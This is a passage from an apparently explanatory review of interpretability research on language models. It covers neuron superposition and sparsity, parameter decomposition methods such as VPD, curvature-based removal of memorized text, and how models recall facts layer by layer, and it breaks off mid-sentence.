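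One result is that the model's largest virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. It usually does little harm because the rest of the model outweighs it. At the "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, the direct path, attention and the MLP each gave their highest score to a different wrong token. The correct token, "E", had the highest combined score because all three scored it fairly high.

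To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. If *a* is the list of what the weight adds to each logit and *p* is the model's output distribution, the effectiveness is about

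½ E[Var_*p*(*a*)]

or half the variance of *a* across possible next tokens, averaged over the text. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, and this measure correctly gives zero for it.

The researchers replaced the MLP's neurons with features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Large virtual weights were often unimportant, and small ones sometimes mattered. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the weights raised the loss, which was about 3.3, by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

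Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a model simple enough to read. But in a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped at least slightly. Keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4 percent of the weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99 percent of the benefit would take 13.6 percent of the weights. They think the model might look simpler if it were described with different features. Researchers have also tried splitting the weights into components.

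Their clearest case of interference, from "IN" to "utions", shows that a trained language model's residual stream carries more connections than can fit without conflict. The case involves neither neurons nor learned features, so this finding doesn't depend on which account of the model's neurons is right.

### Cammarata's argument against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that made superposition popular. He had helped to produce some of that evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

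Cammarata now objects that no later neuron recovers it. The objection is serious because storing a feature in superposition only helps if something reads it back out, as the averages do in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. Cammarata adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind. Another famous InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now explains this by saying that the neuron detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

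He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained version, which had the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things. The basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues could not have shown this, because its features were independent and so shared no broader category. When the researchers made features correlated, some merged into a shared direction when the model didn't have room to represent them all separately.

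To explain neurons that still seem to have several functions, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role spreads step by step to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end might think the combination was arbitrary.

His essay and the studies that followed it involve three separate claims, each with different evidence: that only a few neurons matter at any one time, that people can describe what a neuron does, and that networks do not use superposition.

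### How many neurons a model needs at once

Before the essay appeared, Arora and colleagues had already tested how many neurons a model needs for a simple grammatical task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B beginnings of sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured the difference *m* between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They then looked for a small set of units *C* that could produce this difference while everything else stayed at its average activation. The score for a set is

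faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(∅))

where *m*(∅) is the value with every unit at its average. A set that does everything the full model does scores 1.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons because those used the MLP's output vector, whose individual coordinates have no special role. Using the neurons' own activations instead reduced the number of units needed about a hundredfold, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

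*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ordinary text instead of one task. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

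*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 7.8 percent figure excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same rise in loss.

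They applied the same limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share of neurons that a model needed per token fell with size, but the number rose:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
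| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So neurons are sparse in the sense that a model can do without most of them on any given token. But a complete explanation of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to account for hundreds of thousands of active neurons. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' study explain only the choice between two forms of a verb.

Sparse activity doesn't rule out superposition either. In the layer of 10,000 neurons described above, an input with three active features makes only about 2.8 percent of the neurons fire. Yet each neuron takes input from about 100 unrelated features and responds to any of the 4,950 pairs among them, so no short description would fit any neuron in the layer.

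### How well descriptions fit

Earlier attempts to describe neurons had gone badly. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, is very different. He counts a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns against treating these figures as precise. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still be included. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly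 to other voyages and to steam engines.

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons more systematically. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description, which a second model used to predict when the neuron would fire. The second model was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing text that made the neuron fire from random text.

That is an easy comparison, because the topic alone can often distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random one. Accuracy can also mislead when events are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a hundred, and predictions based on its description are right 95 percent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Then only about 16 percent of the passages predicted to make the neuron fire would actually do so.

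Two of their other tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model simulated a neuron's activations token by token from the description alone. When the neuron was strongly active, replacing its real values with the simulated ones repaired 73 percent as much of the damage from switching it off as the best possible replacement could. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

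These results may depend on the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Interpretability is partly meant to help with unexpected behavior, where a description that works only on familiar text would be least reliable.

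Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that some neurons look polysemantic only because researchers describe what activates them and ignore their outputs. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely, a connection that an automated description of its inputs missed. Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors with the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

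The John neuron also fits the conclusion of Niu and colleagues that MLPs store patterns of token expression, because it has a clear function but contains no fact about either John. In a second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering models.

### Whether superposition is absent

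If most neurons have one describable function, superposition is no longer needed to explain most of what they do. But superposition was originally defined as representing more features than there are dimensions, which can happen even when individual neurons are readable. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If even a tenth of these neurons each add a different concept, the stream has to carry about 11 times as many concepts as it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Some of the overlap may come from related meanings, as with different kinds of car, but the residual stream would still be in superposition.

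The evidence about image models also supports a narrower claim than the essay's title makes. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 shows that one network's messy neurons came from a fixable problem with its architecture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, individual neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. This result shows that neurons are not the best units for explaining every network, but it doesn't refute Cammarata, because AlexNet is old enough that it might have similar problems.

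*Media Monitor* also reports several researchers' reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who led the athlete study, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

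Potts's criticism came before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which support the claim about descriptions much better than the essay did. Hilton's criticism applies even if every description is right, because a list of what each neuron does does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata himself has said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

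Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If the same holds for the Merkel prompt, no single neuron would store her mother tongue, and the answer would come from many neurons with more general roles, perhaps some for Germany and others for languages. Each neuron might be easy to describe, but the link between Merkel and German would lie in how the weights combine them.

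## Splitting the weights into working parts

If the link between Merkel and German lies in how the weights combine many neurons, descriptions of individual neurons won't reveal it. Goodfire notes that interpretability research has focused mainly on activations, which don't directly explain the computations that produce them. Even a transcoder imitates an MLP with a wider network, whose parts need not match anything in the original weights. Some researchers have therefore started to take apart the weights themselves.

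### Rank-one pieces

An associative memory starts with pairs of keys and values and adds up their outer products to make a matrix. Parameter decomposition works in the other direction. It starts with a trained matrix and looks for outer products that add up to it:

*W* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each of these rank-one pieces measures how far the input points along *v*ᵢ and outputs *u*ᵢ scaled in proportion. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so their directions can overlap, as features do in superposition.

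Splitting a weight matrix into parts is difficult because many different sums give the same matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus that of (0, 1) with itself. Using (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) instead gives exactly the same matrix, so we can't choose between the pairs from its entries alone, but we can if we also look at the inputs. If every input is a multiple of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first decomposition needs only one piece at a time, while the second always needs both. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for pieces that let the network use as few of them as possible on any one input.

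In 2025, researchers tried splitting weights into working parts mainly on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method that tests the parts by randomly ablating them. It replaced an earlier method that needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings.

### Adversarial ablation

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the test stricter and applied it to a small but complete language model. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

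The pieces and a remainder have to add up to the original weights. A penalty keeps the remainder close to zero, and the method always treats it as unnecessary.

A second network reads the model's activations and gives every piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. One penalty keeps the total importance low. Another is larger for one piece that matters half the time than for two pieces together that each matter a quarter of the time, which discourages pieces with two unrelated functions.

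The method then multiplies each piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a number between 0 and 1, and runs the model with the altered weights. A piece with an importance of 1 stays fully on. A piece with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anything in between, depending on *r*. If it really is unnecessary, none of this should change the model's output, and training penalizes any change. For half of this penalty, the method draws *r* at random. For the other half, an optimizer adjusts *r* to make the output as wrong as it can.

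The optimizer finds errors that random ablation misses. Suppose 100 pieces have an importance of 0, and half of them raise the logit for "German" by 0.1 each while the others lower it by 0.1 each. Switching them all off doesn't change the logit. Random values of *r* typically shift it by only about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. But switching off only the 50 pieces that lower the logit raises it by 5.

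Testing many combinations of pieces also rules out a decomposition that merely lists the training data. Such a decomposition would have a separate piece for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text when all the other pieces are off. It would pass a test that keeps only the important pieces on, but would fail once some of the others were turned back on.

The test can be too strict, though. In a network with superposition, inactive features add small errors that normally cancel out. An unrestricted optimizer could keep only the errors with the same sign, as in the example with "German", and so make harmless noise look important. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimizer reuse its choices across many inputs, so that it has to find faults that recur. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness the test should require.

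### What the pieces do in a small model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings, which can also hold facts. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them, or 2.1 percent, at each token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces on but without the remainder, 2.84 with random ablation, and 2.94 with only the important pieces, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The pieces that VPD discards as unnecessary are therefore still useful. The optimizer could also break the decomposition if it had enough time. The divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps, when the two had almost nothing in common.

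Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once and measuring how much the loss rose. With the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained to match each layer's output. But VPD trains on the model's final output, and it lost this advantage when the transcoders did too. The best of those transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

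However, when these transcoders were trained on the intact model's activations and then given activations that earlier transcoders had altered, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD did about equally well with either kind of activation. It also doesn't keep splitting its pieces more finely as more become available. When the researchers made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

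VPD also works on attention, which transcoders and sparse autoencoders have struggled with. If *x* is the vector at the current position and *y* the vector at an earlier one, splitting the query and key matrices into pieces turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (*x* · *v*_q)(*u*_q · *u*_k)(*v*_k · *y*)

Here q indexes the query pieces and k the key pieces. The middle factor also depends on the distance between the positions. Each *u* has a separate part for every head, so one pair can act in several heads. In the second layer, a single pair directs attention to recent tokens. Both pieces are important at more than 96 percent of tokens, and removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Another query piece, located mainly in two heads, responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention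 to an earlier "it" or "there".

### Tracing "her" back to "princess"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues again used adversarial ablation to search for the pieces that mattered for this prediction, and kept 150. They then estimated how strongly each piece influenced later ones.

One route starts at "princess", where the first layer's MLP adds information that the word is female. The last layer's attention carries this information to the position of "lost". When the researchers removed the piece that writes it there, the model's top prediction became "his". Another route starts at "lost", where the third layer's MLP detects a verb and makes pronouns more likely. The first route resembles the way Pythia handles athletes, where an early MLP supplies an attribute at the subject's position and attention moves it later. The query and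 key pieces on this route are active almost everywhere, so whatever is specific to princesses must be in the MLP and in what the attention layer copies. One of the MLP pieces has no single clear role, since it responds to some scientific text as well as to female names.

Without the adversarial test, the search kept only six pieces. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when the optimizer chose which of the other pieces to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150 pieces. The six pieces are only part of the mechanism, because they promote "her" but don't counteract the rest of the network when it promotes other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much earlier work on circuits has the same problem, because it tested components without adversarial ablation.

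The corresponding six pieces for "The prince lost his crown" are less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those pieces, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and that the information about princesses overrides this default.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece in the third layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", but not on colons elsewhere. They left its reading vector *v* alone and replaced what it writes, *u*, with a multiple of the unembedding vector for the letter "o":

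*W*′ = *W* − (*u* + α*e*)*v*ᵀ

where *e* is that unembedding vector scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. (The minus sign before α is there because this piece's match with its input is negative when it is active.) The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

The researchers compared this hand edit with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small correction to a matrix. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers acknowledge that they chose an example where the model had a few pieces devoted to this specific task. A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, gives some further support, because fine-tuning worked better once its author trained just the one piece whose description mentioned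 only German.

### Larger models

In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The network that scores importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. By a rough count, training this network took about twice as much computation as training the language model, not including the search for harmful ablations.

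*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) describes a variant that takes less compute. The method learns features of the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and ties one piece of the weights to each feature. A piece is on only when its feature is active. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

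They tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. A language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time:

| Model | New variant | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

On Qwen3 8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature was also 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, while for VPD the ratio was 0.9. VPD needs careful tuning for each new model, so another team's attempt may understate how well it can work. Still, these results make it hard to call VPD ready for large models.

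The new variant has not been used to decompose a whole large model either. The only whole model Cao and colleagues decomposed was GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 pieces across 72 matrices. In one of its MLPs, a piece that responds to names such as NBC and Fox feeds into another that responds to news in general. The variant also omits the tests under independent ablation, because they had mixed or harmful effects on its results. Its pieces are easier to interpret, but they have not passed the test that showed the six-piece circuit to be incomplete.

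### Whether there is one right decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times with different random starting points and matched each piece to the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, the average similarity was 0.52 for the vectors that pieces use to read their input and 0.48 for the vectors they write. Untrained vectors scored 0.13, and ordinary transcoders scored 0.81. The researchers suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. If so, the 150 pieces behind "her" are one valid way to divide up the computation, and another run might divide it differently.

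VPD also depends on pieces being unnecessary some of the time. It would have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token, as a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) raises a related doubt that a learned decomposition may reflect the objective used to find it rather than the model's own computation. It proposes training transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that researchers can interpret the remaining weights directly. This avoids the problem for new models but doesn't help with existing ones.

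### Recitation, facts and arithmetic

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weights without any training. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights move in a given direction.

For each matrix, they recorded the activations *a* going in and the gradients *g* coming back during backpropagation, and averaged the outer products *aa*ᵀ and *gg*ᵀ over about 20 million tokens. Let *v*ⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the first average, and *u*ᵢ and λᵢ those of the second. The matrix can then be written as

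*W* = Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

and the curvature in the direction *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ is approximately λᵢμⱼ.

For a single memorized passage, the loss is sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights ruins the recitation. But each passage depends on its own directions. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a million and 0 for the others averages only 0.0001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected that removing the directions with low average curvature would eliminate recitation and spare general skills.

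They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, in two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping the highest-curvature directions that made up 60 percent of the total. The edited model recited only 3.4 percent of passages that it had previously reproduced almost perfectly. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
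| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit did some general damage, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. But the model could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the information, so that damage can't explain most of the loss in recall from memory.

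Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78 percent for naming a company's CEO, one of the least common relations, but barely changed for common ones such as a country's largest city. The method is partly responsible, because a direction that serves only rare facts is seldom used in the text and so has a low average curvature.

The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorized sums of this kind, or it may calculate them with precise directions that have few other uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

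Similarly, accuracy scores alone can't show whether the edit erased the facts from layers 23 to 25 or disrupted a step that retrieves them from weights elsewhere.

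## How one fact is recalled, layer by layer

To tell whether a fact has been erased or can no longer be retrieved, researchers have traced facts through a transformer from the first layer to the last. In the usual account of how a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", attention in the earliest layers gathers information from the whole name at its last token. MLP layers add attributes of Merkel to the vector at that token, a stage known as enrichment. Attention also brings the relation, "mother tongue", to the last token of the prompt, "is". In later layers, attention heads at "is" read from Merkel's position and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

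Nanda and colleagues found much the same sequence for athletes in Pythia. Experiments on other facts and models mostly support this sequence, but one also revealed a second route, in which the layers at the last token supply the answer themselves.

### Gathering the name

Attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so a name's last token is the first position that can combine the whole name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found far more information about the subject there than at the name's first token (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). In Pythia, attention combined the name's tokens mostly in layers 0 and 1.

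The combined vector need not contain the name in a form the model can write out. Hochman and colleagues took the vector at a name's last token from each layer the model needed for the fact, and inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model write the name. They recovered the full name for only 12.9 percent of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1 percent in Qwen3 8B, although both models answered all the original prompts correctly.

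### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find which activations matter for recalling a fact. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and they record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they add the same noise but reset a single activation *h* to its clean value and let the model compute everything after it.

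Let *P* be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, *P*\* in the corrupted run and *P*\*(*h*) in the run with *h* restored. Then

total effect = *P* − *P*\*
indirect effect of *h* = *P*\*(*h*) − *P*\*

If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.5 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.3, the total effect is 0.4 and the indirect effect is 0.2.

Averaged across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring the vector at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from there. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

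A clean vector in a low layer might help only because it gives later MLPs a clean input. To check this, Meng and colleagues restored the vector while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring it in higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding the attention outputs instead caused no such change. Recall therefore depends on how the middle MLPs process the name, and this processing is complete by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these MLPs adds properties of the subject to the vector, and later tested this by editing one MLP's weights.

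### What enrichment adds

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to read the enriched vector at the subject's last token. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens in layer 22 of the 28-layer open model GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The vector contained many facts about the subject, not only the one needed to complete the prompt.

To measure this in bulk, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and defined

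attributes rate = share of the vector's top 50 tokens that are among those words

The rate rose from layer to layer and reached nearly 50 percent. It was much lower for the subject's token embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the best embedding in each name averaged 19 percent, and the average of a name's embeddings scored 4 percent. When the researchers set the early MLPs' outputs at the subject's last token to zero, ten layers at a time, the rate at layer 40 fell by about 88 percent. Setting attention outputs to zero in the same way lowered it by less than 30 percent.

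A vector with a high attributes rate can still contain false information. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The early MLPs seem to add whatever the training text associates with a name, so later layers have to do more than copy the strongest association.

Enrichment for a single fact can finish early. Hochman and colleagues froze the subject's vector at one layer, used it in place of all later versions, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts it was layer 15 or even 20. (Other layers can often do the same job.)

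However, the finished vector was often not enough by itself. When the researchers kept it but replaced all its earlier versions with another subject's, Llama gave a wrong answer for 44.5 percent of facts and Qwen for 56 percent. In those cases, later positions must also use what they read from the name before its enrichment is complete.

MLPs may not be central to recall in every family of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms their central role in GPT-type models but finds that recall in Qwen models depends more on attention than on MLPs. Most of the evidence for enrichment comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are both GPT-type models.

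### Blocking attention to find the order of events

Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout to find out when the relation and the subject reach the last token. They blocked the attention that carries this information there. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its match scores into shares. Setting the score between the last token and an earlier position to −∞ makes that position's share 0, because exp(−∞) = 0, so the head collects nothing from it.

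Researchers blocked the last token from attending to either the subject's tokens or the other tokens. They blocked nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at only one layer can often get through at the next. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last token receives the relation first and information about the subject later, whether the subject comes before or after the relation in the prompt.

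Word order affects what information can reach the MLPs at the name. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name comes before the question, so the MLPs there can't use the question. In the Merkel prompt, "mother tongue" comes before the name, so attention could bring it to the name and the MLPs could look up only her language. Hochman and colleagues found no strong difference between the two orders, but few of their prompts put the name first.

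Attention knockout shows where information moves directly to the last token. It can miss an indirect route, in which information about the name first moves to an intermediate token, then to the last token in a later layer.

### Extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues next tested whether attention heads bring the answer itself to the last token or only general information about the subject. They applied the logit lens to each attention layer's output at that token. For 68.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the top token from at least one attention layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention layers to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to the tokens that express the relation reduced it to 31.5 percent, so extracting the answer usually requires attention to both.

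The heads also selected among the subject's attributes. The answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the vocabulary in the enriched vector they read from, and first in the attention layer's output. When the researchers replaced the enriched vector with the subject's vectors from early layers, extraction became up to 50 percent less common, which confirms that it depends on enrichment.

Some of the link between subject and answer may be in the heads' own weights. With *e*ₜ as the embedding of a token in the name and *e*ᵤ as that of a possible answer, a head's weights connect the two with strength

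*e*ₜ *W*_V *W*_O *e*ᵤᵀ

In GPT-2 XL, at least one head ranked the answer among its ten strongest connections from a token in the subject's name in 30 percent of the cases where an attention layer extracted the answer. In GPT-J, the figure was 39 percent. This test is only an approximation because it uses token embeddings, while in a real run the heads receive enriched vectors.

### Several weak contributions

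So far, the account suggests that a head picks out "German" in one step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia 2.8B adds up several contributions, many of which would not give the right answer alone. They measured how much each part of the model adds directly to each logit, which is possible because the final vector is a sum of all the parts' contributions. A head's contribution can be split further by the position it reads from. From position *j*, it adds

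*A*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ *W*_V *W*_O · *e*

to the logit of a token with unembedding vector *e*.

The researchers found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

- *Subject heads* read the name and promote its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One promotes "basketball" even for "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- *Relation heads* read the relation and promote many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, with almost no regard to the subject.
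- *Mixed heads* do both.
- *MLPs* promote many answers of the right type, much as relation heads do.

A small example shows how these add up. The scores are invented, and the candidates are the right answer, another fact about Merkel and another language:

| Contribution | German | Berlin | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
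| MLPs | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The subject heads alone would rank "Berlin" first, and the relation heads alone would rank "French" first. The MLPs don't distinguish "French" from "German". The mixed heads rank "German" first, but with a probability of only 58 percent among the three candidates. With all four contributions, "German" gets 89 percent. It is the only candidate that is both an attribute of Merkel and a language, so every row supports it. Softmax then widens its lead, because adding 1 to a logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

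Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads ignore the subject by replacing the outputs of the strongest ones with outputs from other prompts. This did not lower performance on average. They suspect that training favors summing several shallow computations because these are easier to build than one long chain.

Extraction therefore doesn't require any single head to find the answer, because part of the selection happens only when the scores are combined in the output. Attention also contributes to the selection, since the relation can influence how strongly a subject head attends to the name. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, all of which had the right answer among the model's top ten predictions. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

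### One linear map per relation

A head applies a fixed linear map to each vector it reads. If heads do most of the extraction, a linear map might also describe the whole step from a subject's vector to the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with one map for each relation:

*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and *o* is the final vector at the end of the prompt. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same *W* and *b* should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

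The researchers calculated *W* by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight examples, rather than training *W* on the answers. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. The constant β corrects for these averages underestimating how much the output changes.

The tests covered 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and social biases. For 48 percent of them, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. The map did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, so it depends on enrichment.

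The map also works in reverse. To make the model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist, one can solve for the change in his vector that would produce the new output *o*′:

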